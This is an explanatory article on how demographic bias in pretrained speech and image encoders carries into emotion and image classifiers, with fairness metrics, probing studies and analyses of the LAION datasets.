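# Bias inherited from pretrained speech and vision encoders, and its effect on classifiers across demographic groups

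## Pretrained encoders and the classifiers built on them

Programs that recognise emotion in a voice or face, or that sort photographs into categories, often have two parts. The larger part is an encoder, a big neural network that somebody has already trained on a huge collection of recordings or images. It turns each new recording or image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The smaller part is a head, a simple classifier that the developer trains to turn embeddings into the labels the product needs. Reusing an encoder saves a great deal of labour, but a developer who trains the head on carefully balanced examples still relies on the encoder's training data, which someone else collected for another purpose. If those data favoured some groups of people, the finished classifier may make more mistakes about other groups or score them differently. The persistence of an encoder's bias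 in the classifier is called bias transfer.

Call centres already use such programs. Engage AI, from the headset maker Jabra, monitors tone of voice during a call to support the agent, and it draws on the work of the Munich firm audEERING, according to UC Today's *Real-Time Voice Analytics Boosts the Value of Customer Sentiment*. audEERING's white paper on its devAIce software, *What the voice reveals* (2026), lists call centres among the uses. It says the software produces a score from -1 to 1 for how negative or positive a speaker sounds, and a level from 0 to 1 for each of anger, happiness, neutral and sadness. *Prohibited practices*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's list of AI uses banned under European law, includes call centres that track their employees' emotions by voice. A summary by the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, places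 the tracking of customers' emotions outside that ban.

In *Speech Emotion Recognition for Call Centers using Self-supervised Models*, Martín-Doñas, López and colleagues (2024) describe in full how they built a similar tool for two Spanish call centres, one for customer support and one for debt collection. Software first separates the customer's voice from the agent's, drops stretches where both talk at once, and cuts long turns into clips of under 20 seconds. The average clip lasts 7.3 seconds in the support centre and 9.1 in the debt centre. An encoder (WavLM, or a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0) converts each clip into a sequence of vectors, one for roughly every 20 milliseconds of sound, so a 7.3-second clip yields about 365. The system averages these into a single vector, the clip's embedding. The head, a support vector machine, is a standard classifier that draws boundaries through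 the space of embeddings and outputs a label such as calm, nervous or annoyed.

On the debt-collection calls, this head reached an F1 score of 64 out of 100 with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. F1 balances missed and false detections, and is averaged here over the classes. The same head scored 56 with a standard hand-designed set of voice measurements, and random guessing scored 26. More elaborate neural heads did about as well as the simple one, so most of the improvement came from the encoder, the only component that neither call centre helped train.

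### How encoders are pretrained

Pretraining needs a task that supplies its own answers, because nobody can label hundreds of thousands of hours of speech by hand. The method behind *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) hides stretches of a recording and trains the network on a contrastive task: given the surrounding sound, pick the true content of a hidden stretch from a set of decoys. Its base version learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, replaced the decoys with cluster labels. They sorted short frames of sound into 100 clusters by simple acoustic measurements, then trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. For the second round they clustered the network's own features into 500 groups and trained again. The quantity that training minimises is

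$$L = -\sum_{t \in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde{X}, t)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $z_t$ the cluster of frame $t$, and $\tilde{X}$ the recording with its gaps. HuBERT's audio, too, came from English audiobooks, read by volunteers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept this objective in *WavLM* but made the input harder. They mixed noise or a second speaker into a fifth of the training clips, but the model still had to predict the clusters of the main speaker's clean speech. They also worried that audiobooks sound unlike the recordings people want to analyse, so they added podcasts, YouTube audio and European Parliament debates, bringing the training data to 94,000 hours of English.

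Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper's encoder and decoder together to transcribe speech. They used 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English. A developer building an emotion classifier keeps the encoder and discards the decoder. Transcripts record words but very little of how someone spoke them, so any information about tone of voice in a Whisper embedding is a by-product of learning to transcribe.

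Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP's image encoder alongside a text encoder on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions, then raises the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones. A photograph's embedding therefore ends up close to the embeddings of the words people online put beside similar photographs.

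In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained an image encoder without captions. They fed different crops of the same image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trained the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The 142 million training images came largely from the web, where an automatic pipeline selected pictures resembling those in established datasets and blurred identifiable faces. *UltraBench 2* (2026) reports that the successor, DINOv3, was trained on 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

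Face-recognition encoders are trained to identify people. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to sort 5.8 million photographs into 85,000 people, with a penalty that makes the network represent photographs of the same person similarly and those of different people differently. It then removed the layer that assigns identities and kept the 512 numbers produced by the layer beneath it. Researchers also use such numbers to recognise expressions, which is surprising because they should change little when a person stops smiling. For example, *LaScA* (2026) tested three pretrained face encoders, including one trained on the face-recognition dataset VGGFace2, as inputs to a shared head that predicts affect.

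### Frozen encoders, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

Write $f_\theta$ for an encoder with weights $\theta$, and $x$ for a clip that yields $T$ vectors. The simplest complete classifier is then

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_\theta(x)_t, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$$

where $z$ is the embedding, $W$ and $b$ are the weights of a linear head, and $p$ holds one probability per label. With a frozen encoder, training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. (When the aim is to find out what information the embeddings hold, researchers call such a head a linear probe.) Fine-tuning adjusts $\theta$ too, or a part of it. Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, left the first, convolutional layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT alone and trained the rest.

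Zero-shot use requires no labelled examples of the new task. With CLIP, the developer writes out the names of the classes, the text encoder turns each name into a vector, and the classifier assigns each image to the class whose vector is closest to the image's own. In 2021, zero-shot CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

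Fine-tuning usually gives the more accurate classifier. In results compiled by Wagner and colleagues for IEMOCAP, a set of dialogues between actors, the smaller HuBERT scored 64.9% with its weights frozen and 69.7% after fine-tuning, when tested on speakers who were not in the training data. Yet frozen encoders remain common, mainly because labels are scarce. The call centres in Spain each supplied about 60 hours of audio, but the recordings were confidential, which ruled out cheap crowdsourcing, and each company's budget limited how much its trained raters could label. The support centre had around 20,500 labelled clips and the debt centre around 12,100. Freezing the encoder leaves far fewer weights to train. WavLM's large version has 317 million, while a linear head that sorts its 1,024-number embeddings into four emotions has 4,100.

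For air traffic control, *V2TATC* (2026) likewise keeps a Whisper encoder of 1.5 billion weights frozen, for three reasons: its embeddings already cope with noisy speech; fine-tuning would need far more data than exist and could erase what the encoder had learned; and training only a small number of weights makes good use of few examples. In computer vision, freezing the encoder can also save computation. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, argue for one frozen encoder that serves many tasks, since a single pass over an image then supplies every head.

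The loss from freezing is often tolerable. On SUPERB, a benchmark that puts small heads on frozen speech encoders, Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 an emotion accuracy of 35.4% with plain spectral features, 63.4% with the base wav2vec 2.0, 64.9% with the base HuBERT and 70.6% with the large WavLM. Developers still work from this premise. For example, *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) starts from the finding that simple networks on frozen wav2vec 2.0 embeddings give competitive emotion recognition, and examines how much added complexity a clinical task needs. But freezing limits what developers can do about fairness, because their own data can change only how the head weighs the embeddings. If the embeddings hold little information about emotion in some group's voices, training the head on balanced data cannot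 restore it.

### What an emotion label records

Emotion classifiers predict either categories or positions on a scale. The raters in Spain chose among calm, nervous, angry, annoyed, surprised and satisfied. Martín-Doñas and colleagues later merged angry with annoyed because the classifiers often confused them, and dropped surprised because it had too few examples. The main scales are valence, which measures how pleasant or unpleasant an expressed emotion is, and arousal, which measures how calm or agitated it is. Furious anger and joy can both be high in arousal, but they differ in valence.

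For valence the usual measure of success is the concordance correlation coefficient. With predictions $x$, labels $y$, their means $\mu$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, it is

$$\mathrm{CCC} = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + (\mu_x - \mu_y)^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. The last term in the denominator penalises a constant offset, so a classifier that rates one group's speech as more negative than the raters did scores lower on that group even if it ranks the clips correctly. devAIce scores 0.64 for valence on a standard test set of podcast speech.

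All of these labels record what listeners perceived, and nobody asked the callers what they felt, so an "error" by one of these classifiers is a departure from the raters' judgement. audEERING trains on the average of several raters' scores and notes that a single rating can be far from that average. The call-centre project could afford only two raters per clip. In the support centre they agreed on 82% of labels, but many clips were plainly calm, so much of that agreement could be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16 there and 0.67 in the debt centre, where emotions were stronger. Most disagreements were over whether a clip was emotional at all, and the researchers gave those clips the emotional label because discarding them gave worse results. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and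 colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for faces, where annotators label the expression on display and the felt emotion is a separate and harder target.

### Three measures of difference between groups

The table gives invented results for a tool that flags angry callers so that a supervisor can step in. It covers 100 clips from each of two groups. Raters heard anger in 20 of each group's clips.

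| Raters' label and tool's prediction | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry, flagged (correct) | 10 | 18 |
| Angry, not flagged (wrong) | 10 | 2 |
| Not angry, flagged (wrong) | 2 | 10 |
| Not angry, not flagged (correct) | 78 | 70 |

The accuracy gap is the difference between the groups in the share of correct predictions. Here it is zero, since the tool is right about 88 clips in each group. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, whatever the labels say. It flags 12% of group A and 28% of group B, a difference of 16 percentage points. Equalized odds requires equal flagging rates among people with the same label:

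$$P(\text{flag} \mid Y = y, A) = P(\text{flag} \mid Y = y, B) \quad \text{for } y = \text{angry and } y = \text{not angry}$$

The tool meets neither condition. It catches 50% of the angry clips in group A and 90% in group B, and it wrongly flags 2.5% of the clips that are not angry in group A and 12.5% in group B. A customer who is not angry is therefore five times as likely to get a supervisor if they are from group B. A developer who compared only accuracy would have missed these differences.

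audEERING applies the idea behind equalized odds by checking whether its software over-predicts an emotion for one group, and reports differences of up to 0.1 in recall and precision by self-reported gender. For a numerical output such as valence there is no settled definition. Wagner and colleagues note that most approaches ask for equal average predictions, and themselves use the difference in CCC between women and men. The measures can conflict when groups differ in how often raters hear anger, and those that depend on labels take the raters' word as correct.

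Inherited bias reaches people in three steps. Pretraining data that favour some groups shape the encoder, the encoder's embeddings carry the imbalance into the classifier, and the classifier's unequal errors or scores affect people, such as the caller whom the tool wrongly marks as angry. Each step needs its own evidence, because a classifier head may not use a biased feature in its embeddings, and a disparity in a finished classifier may come entirely from the small labelled dataset rather than the encoder.

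## Three ways an encoder can be biased, and how each is measured

The encoder in a tool that flags angry callers could be biased in three ways. It could have association bias, which means that embeddings of one group lie closer to embeddings of pleasant or unpleasant things than another group's do. For example, it might place one group's ordinary speech close to recordings of hostile speech. The embeddings might also reveal which group a caller belongs to, and a classifier head trained on them could rely on that information even though the developer never supplied it. Finally, the embeddings might hold less information about emotion in one group's voices than in another's, which is called unequal feature quality.

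Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues at Meta made an earlier attempt to separate such problems in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which proposed three tests for image encoders. One counts how often a classifier puts an offensive label, such as the name of an ape or "prison", among its top five guesses for a photograph of a person. Another compares how well a classifier recognizes household objects across regions and incomes. The third takes a photograph of a face, finds the faces with the most similar embeddings, and counts how many share its gender. The first two tests depend on a full classifier, so they cannot separate the encoder's contribution from the head's. Later work mostly examines the embeddings directly, or uses a head too simple to affect the result much.

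### The embedding association test

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to look for unconscious attitudes. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can, pressing, for example, one key for flowers and pleasant things and another for insects and unpleasant things. If they respond faster with this pairing than with the reverse, psychologists infer that they associate flowers with pleasantness. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) replaced response times with cosine similarities between word embeddings, and reproduced a range of human biases in embeddings trained on web text. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) extended the test to images.

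The test needs four sets of embeddings. $X$ and $Y$ contain the two groups, $A$ contains pleasant things and $B$ unpleasant ones. For each embedding $w$ in $X$ or $Y$, the association score is its average similarity to the pleasant set minus its average similarity to the unpleasant set:

$$s(w) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w, b)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores:

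$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\mathrm{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

A positive $d$ means group $X$ lies closer to the pleasant set than group $Y$ does. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. To test whether chance could explain the result, researchers pool the embeddings in $X$ and $Y$ and split them into two equal sets in every possible way. The $p$-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the original one.

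This example uses four invented recordings, two from each group. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has only two numbers, and there is only one pleasant recording, at (1, 0), and one unpleasant recording, at (0, 1).

| Recording | Embedding | Similarity to pleasant | Similarity to unpleasant | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group X, first | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Group X, second | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | -0.20 |
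| Group Y, first | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Group Y, second | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | -0.68 |

Group X averages 0.24 and group Y -0.24, a difference of 0.48. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.50, so $d$ is 0.96, a large effect. This calculation divides by four to get the variance, while *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three and gives a $d$ of 0.83. But four recordings are very weak evidence. There are six ways to assign them to the two groups, and one of the six gives a larger difference than the real assignment, so $p$ is 1/6, or about 0.17.

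The effect size has a more basic weakness. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved that with one embedding in each of the four sets, $d$ is always 2 or -2, however slight the difference in similarity. They could make "door" appear more masculine or more feminine than "curtain" by changing the pair of gendered words used for comparison. Larger sets avoid this extreme, but $d$ still measures a difference relative to the spread of the scores. If every score in the table were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 0.96. It is therefore a better guide to how consistently two groups differ than to whether the difference is big enough to change a classifier's output.

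Steed and Caliskan applied the test to iGPT and SimCLRv2, two image encoders from 2020 that learned without labels, and looked for 15 biases that psychologists had documented in people. Eight of them appeared in at least one encoder. Both encoders placed flowers closer than insects to pleasant images ($d$ of 0.34 for iGPT and 1.69 for SimCLRv2), and both placed men closer to careers and women closer to family (0.62 and 0.74). Lighter-skinned faces were closer to pleasant images in iGPT ($d$ of 1.26) but not in SimCLRv2. These effect sizes are not comparable to those from human studies, which measure the associations of individual people.

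The seven tests that found nothing significant all used small sets of images. The comparison of European Americans with African Americans, for instance, had six per group. A null result from so few images is weak evidence that there is no bias, and *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) argues more generally that the test can confirm a bias but cannot prove that there is none. Researchers still use this type of test widely, and *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) uses it to survey 131 CLIP models.

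### Group identity in the embeddings

To test whether embeddings reveal a person's group, researchers train a linear probe to predict the group and test it on people who were not in the training data. *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to every layer of several versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0. It uses two datasets of short smart-speaker commands, both designed for checking fairness in speech recognition. The Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset has 1,038 speakers, some as young as nine, with labels for gender, age and dialect. Meta's Fair-speech corpus has 593 adult speakers and adds labels for ethnicity, socio-economic background and whether English is their native language.

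The researchers' first probes did far better on the training speakers than on new ones, because they had memorised each speaker's group. The researchers therefore added a step that reduced each embedding to five numbers before the probe predicted the group. They trained this step to keep information about the group while making individual speakers hard to tell apart.

Gender was the only attribute that the probes detected almost perfectly. Their accuracy on age, dialect and native language was better than chance but far from perfect. Ethnicity was barely detectable in some encoders and undetectable in others, and socio-economic background was not consistently detectable in any. The large version of WavLM held the most information about groups, and a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 53 languages held about as much as one trained only on English.

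Fine-tuning the encoders for speech recognition made gender and age much harder to detect in the later layers, but left dialect, ethnicity and native language about as detectable as before. Fine-tuning to identify speakers preserved gender and age instead. The researchers' explanation is that gender and age mostly affect the sound of a voice, such as its pitch, which isn't needed for transcription, while dialect and native language affect pronunciation and pauses, which help in working out the words. A developer who starts from an encoder fine-tuned for transcription should therefore expect its last layers to hold less information about a caller's gender, but probably as much about the caller's native language.

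A probe can show that the information is there without showing that a classifier uses it. To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see whether the predictions change. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, did this with a version of CLIP trained on the LAION-2B image collection. The encoder's output is a sum of contributions from its parts, including 384 attention heads, which combine information from different regions of the image and are unrelated to the classifier head. For each attention head, the researchers averaged its contribution over photographs of people in one occupation, then compared the average with CLIP's text embeddings for that occupation and for terms such as "woman" and "man". They flagged attention heads whose average aligned clearly with one gender. To test each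 flagged head, they replaced its output with its average over all images, which removes whatever it contributes about a particular photograph.

The test set had 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations, from the FACET benchmark. Zero-shot CLIP named the occupation correctly 64.3% of the time. In 19 occupations its predictions differed significantly between men and women, and in seven they differed between age groups. The researchers measured the differences with Cramér's V, which is 0 when men and women in the same occupation receive the same mix of predicted labels and 1 when gender and prediction are as closely linked as possible.

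Neutralising four attention heads, all in the last three layers, lowered the average V for gender from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy to 64.7%. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average over ten trials.

That change was modest overall but large in some occupations. Before the intervention, CLIP labelled 78.2% of female doctors and 39.4% of male doctors as nurses. Afterwards, the figures were 55.3% and 36.7%, and the share of female doctors labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%. One attention head in the final layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in V for doctors. However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points because the same gender information had helped CLIP recognise them. The researchers therefore offer the method for diagnosis and advise against using it as a remedy.

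Age information was harder to locate. Neutralising three flagged attention heads reduced the average V for age only from 0.224 to 0.222. CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and the intervention slightly widened this gap, though there were only 29 older guards. The study does not establish whether age information is spread across many components or the method is worse at finding it. The gender result has a weakness too, because the researchers chose the flagging cut-offs that most reduced V on the test photographs. The random trials only partly address this, since nobody searched among the random sets for the best one.

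### Unequal feature quality

The most direct way to look for unequal quality is to train the simplest possible head on frozen embeddings and compare its errors between groups. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, did this at every layer of eight speech encoders: two sizes of WavLM, four versions of wav2vec 2.0 (including one trained on 53 languages and one trained only on French), a self-supervised encoder called BEST-RQ, and Whisper's encoder. On each layer they trained one linear probe to transcribe speech and another to identify the speaker, and ran every experiment five times. The recordings again came from Sonos (166 hours) and Fair-speech (56 hours), though Fair-speech has no speaker labels, so it could be used only for transcription.

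For a group $g$, the study defines the relative error as the group's average error minus the average over everyone:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{rel}(g) = \mathrm{Err}_{avg}(g) - \mathrm{Err}_{avg}(\text{all speakers})$$

If a probe got 20% of all words wrong and 26% of children's words, the relative error for children would be 6 percentage points. To get one number for a whole attribute, such as age, the researchers averaged the sizes of these differences over its groups, ignoring their signs:

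$$\mathrm{bias}(V) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{g \in V} \left|\mathrm{Err}_{rel}(g)\right|$$

where $V$ is the set of groups for that attribute. For speech recognition the error is the word error rate, and for speaker identification it is the share of recordings that the probe attributes to the wrong person.

Differences between groups appeared in the first layers of every encoder. Transcription was worse for children and non-native speakers, while speaker identification was worse for children and women. Non-native speakers were about as easy to identify as native speakers.

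The two tasks also showed opposite patterns across layers. Speaker identification worked best in the earliest layers, where the differences between groups were smallest. In deeper layers, errors rose and the differences grew. Transcription was poor in the early layers, and nearly equally poor for every group. Deeper layers made fewer errors overall but improved less for children and non-native speakers, so the layers that transcribed best had close to the largest differences between groups.

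On Sonos, this link between better transcription and larger differences was statistically significant for age and native language in every self-supervised encoder, and for dialect in all but the French one. On Fair-speech, it held for ethnicity in all of them, but for age and native language it did not hold in the WavLM models or the French encoder. A developer who picks the layer with the lowest average word error is therefore likely to pick one with some of the largest differences between groups. The same may not be true of emotion, which neither task measures.

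The researchers slightly overstate their case when they argue that any disparity must come from the encoder because a single linear layer can learn so little bias of its own. A linear probe still fits best the kinds of speakers it sees most often in training, and some people's speech may be harder to transcribe whatever the encoder. One of the study's results points to the second possibility, because the encoder trained only on French showed the same disadvantage for non-native speakers of English as the encoders trained on English. Favouring native English speakers in pretraining cannot have caused the French encoder's disparity. The researchers conclude that some groups in these datasets are probably harder to model in general, so a disparity in embeddings does not by itself show that the pretraining data left a group out.

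They then tested whether fine-tuning would help by training the encoders for speech recognition on part of Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and running the probes again. In a second version, they added a method meant to improve fairness, which attaches two speaker classifiers to the encoder during training. The classifier on a middle layer trains the encoder to keep information about who is speaking, while the one on a late layer uses adversarial training, which penalises the encoder for keeping that information. Both versions transcribed better than the original encoders, especially in the later layers, but had a negligible effect on the differences between groups.

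#### Shifted or scattered embeddings

A companion study, *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (Herron, Rossato and colleagues, 2026), helps to explain why by examining embeddings of phonemes, the individual sounds that make up words. An encoder could serve children badly for two reasons. It might place their "r" sounds in a different part of the embedding space from adults' "r" sounds, so that a head trained mostly on adults fails to recognize them. Or it might place them in the same area but scatter them more widely, so that they overlap with other sounds. More training data from children would correct the shift but would do little about the scatter.

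To tell these apart, the researchers trained linear probes to recognise 25 common phonemes, using 951 Sonos speakers and six encoders. They trained some probes on one group only and others on a balanced mix with the same total number of speakers. Probes trained only on children did worse than balanced ones on every group, including children, whereas they should have done better on children if children's phonemes were mainly shifted. Probes trained only on adults did better on adults than balanced ones in most layers. There was some sign of a shift between dialects, since a probe trained on native, Latino or Asian speakers often worked best for that group, but most of this benefit was in early layers, where phoneme recognition is poor. In the later, more accurate layers, the same groups had the highest accuracy whichever group the probe was trained on.

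The researchers also measured scatter as the squared distance from each phoneme embedding to the three nearest examples of the same phoneme from the same speaker. Scatter was greater for children than for adults, greater for African-American speakers than for white speakers, and about equal for women and men. In every encoder, phonemes with greater scatter were harder to recognise. Adversarial training changed neither the scatter nor the benefit of training on one's own group, which makes sense if the method mainly corrects shifts and shifts are a small part of the problem.

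These results have three weaknesses. Software located the phonemes in each recording, and if it made more mistakes with children's speech, the children's embeddings would look more scattered than they are. Only 98 speakers had an ethnicity label. The correlation between scatter and errors does not establish that one causes the other.

### When one bias occurs without the others

Speech encoders come close to revealing a speaker's sex perfectly while serving both sexes equally well. A probe can predict a speaker's gender from the large version of WavLM almost without error. The phoneme study tested the encoders after fine-tuning for speech recognition. The same encoder's recognition differed by only 0.64% between men and women, compared with 2.7% between children and adults and 4.5% between the best- and worst-served dialect groups. Across all six encoders, the gender gap never exceeded 0.9%.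 Results were similar without fine-tuning. Even the embedding of a single phoneme was enough to predict a speaker's gender fairly well.

This is possible because, as earlier research found, speech encoders store information about speakers and phonemes in roughly perpendicular directions, so a head can use one and ignore the other. The same arrangement can leave the association test at zero. Suppose women and men have identical distributions of embeddings, so $d$ is 0. Now append one more number to each embedding: 1 for women, -1 for men, and 0 for pleasant and unpleasant things. A probe can now identify everyone's sex, but the extra number changes women's and men's cosine similarities in the same way, so $d$ remains 0.

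Whether an encoder works equally well for different groups depends on the task. The encoders that recognised men's and women's phonemes about equally well were worse, in most layers, at identifying individual women than individual men.

Association bias can likewise occur where feature quality is nearly equal. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models*, found that the large wav2vec 2.0 trained on 960 hours of audiobooks placed women's voices closer than men's to positive emotional speech, with a $d$ of 0.58. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, an encoder of the same size and training data showed a gender gap of only 0.21% in phoneme recognition. As a hypothetical example, an encoder might shift every recording from one group by the same amount toward hostile speech. The differences among that group's recordings would remain, so a head trained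 on that group alone would be as accurate as before, but a head trained on both groups might score the shifted group as angrier.

However, an encoder with association bias must also carry some information about group identity. If one group's scores are higher on average, the score itself is a clue to the person's group. The clue can be faint. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.2 would let someone guess the right group only about 54% of the time, and a $d$ of 0.58 about 61%. A weak probe on a small dataset could easily miss a signal this weak.

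In the opposite case, embedding quality differs between groups, but the embeddings reveal little or nothing about group identity. If two groups' embeddings have the same centre for each phoneme but one group's are more spread out, a linear probe can barely separate the groups, yet the group with more scattered embeddings has more errors. Real encoders may come close to this case for ethnicity. On Fair-speech, probes detected ethnicity barely or not at all, while differences in word errors between ethnic groups grew toward the best layers of every self-supervised encoder.

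The evidence is mixed, however, because probes in the phoneme study predicted every demographic attribute fairly well on Sonos, including ethnicity. The researchers suspected the probes were picking up traces of individual speakers' voices. Where scatter causes the gap in errors between groups, erasing group identity from the embeddings would not change that gap.

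## How bias in the training data enters the encoder

The usual explanation for a biased encoder is that its training data left some groups out or showed them in stereotyped ways. That explanation failed in one case, where Herron and colleagues found that non-native speakers of English were at a similar disadvantage whether the encoder was pretrained on English, on many languages or on French alone. The explanation has better support for images with captions, where researchers have counted which groups appear with which words and compared the counts with the trained models.

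### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining adjusts an encoder to lower its average loss over all the training examples. If group $g$ supplies a share $\pi_g$ of the examples and has an average loss of $L_g$, the total is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta)$$

A group that supplies 5% of the recordings has one-nineteenth of the weight in training of everyone else combined. When the encoder can improve for only one of the two, training favours an improvement for the majority over one up to nineteen times as large for the small group. But the same features may work for both. If the features that describe men's voices also describe women's voices well, underrepresentation harms women very little.

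A spurious correlation can do harm even where every group is the same size. CLIP's training raises the similarity between an image and its own caption relative to mismatched pairs. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the similarity that minimises this loss is, apart from a scaling factor and a constant,

$$\log \frac{p(\text{image}, \text{caption})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{caption})}$$

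This is the logarithm of how many times more often the two occur together than they would by chance. Suppose captions containing "nurse" accompany pictures of women twice as often as they would by chance. Training can then lower the loss by moving pictures of women closer to "nurse", even when the pictures show no other sign of nursing.

WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 learn without captions or transcripts, so any association in their embeddings has to come from the audio. Lin and colleagues measured a link between women's voices and positive speech, but it may exist only because cheerful speech and women's voices both tend to be high-pitched.

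Filtering determines which examples enter training. Many web captions describe their images badly, so developers often score each image-caption pair with an existing CLIP model and discard the pairs with low similarity. The scoring model's biases could then pass into the new dataset. One version of CLIP labels most female doctors as nurses, so a filter built on such a model might discard more photographs of women captioned "doctor" than of men. This mechanism is a conjecture, because the evidence on filtering comes from comparing encoders trained on different datasets and does not trace which photographs a filter removed.

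### Who appears in the data

LAION-5B is a collection of about five billion captioned images from the web. Developers have used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion and open versions of CLIP. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from its English and multilingual parts, but fewer than half still led to the original image. They had 79,902 faces left after dropping those smaller than 48 by 48 pixels. They labelled these automatically with the demographic classifiers FairFace and DeepFace and the emotion classifier Emo-AffectNet.

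Both demographic classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, classified 50–60% of the faces as White and far more as aged 20 to 39 than a balanced dataset would contain. FairFace classified 57–61% of the faces as male, and DeepFace over 70%. Young women were overrepresented relative to the dataset's overall mix, and middle-aged and older women were underrepresented. The multilingual part was slightly more varied in race and age but had an even larger majority of men.

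Most faces looked happy or neutral, and few showed fear, disgust or surprise. The researchers measured links between emotion and gender with Ducher's Z, which is 0 when two attributes are independent, 1 when they overlap as much as their sizes allow, and -1 when they overlap as little as possible. Z was 0.42 for anger and being male, so if 60% of all the faces are men's, about 77% of the angry faces are too. Z was 0.19 for happiness and being female.

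All of these figures depend on the automatic labels. On benchmark photographs, FairFace classifies race correctly for 93.7% of White faces but only 75.4% of others. If those rates held for LAION and the measured White share were 55%, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 59%, depending on how many of the misclassified non-White faces were labeled White. White faces would almost certainly still be the largest group.

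The emotion result is less reliable. Emo-AffectNet correctly classifies 66.4% of the faces in its benchmark, and if it tends to rate men's faces as angrier, the stereotype would appear in the results whether or not the dataset contained it. The narrow confidence interval for men and anger, 0.40 to 0.43, accounts only for sampling error.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled every person they could in an earlier, smaller LAION collection, using the 91% of its images that they had managed to download in 2022. Three multimodal language models labelled a sample. The researchers then trained classifiers, mainly on the images where all three models agreed, and used them to label about 200 million people. In a check of 648 images, the race classifier agreed with human annotators (kappa 0.638) almost as much as the annotators agreed with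 each other (0.654). Neither figure is high, because perceived race is partly a matter of opinion.

The classifiers labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women. They labelled 28% as White, roughly four times as many as they labelled Black, the next largest group, and could not assign a race to more than half. To look for stereotypes, the researchers selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share in those images with its share in the whole dataset.

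| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | -22% |
| East Asian | -22% |

These percentages convert into the ratio in CLIP's ideal similarity. A 206% increase means the pairing occurs 3.06 times as often as chance predicts, and a 22% decrease means it occurs 0.78 times as often. Other things being equal, an encoder that fitted these counts perfectly would therefore treat a crime-related caption as about four times as likely for a person who looks Middle Eastern as for one who looks White. Some of the captions may accurately report real events, but the training objective rewards the link either way.

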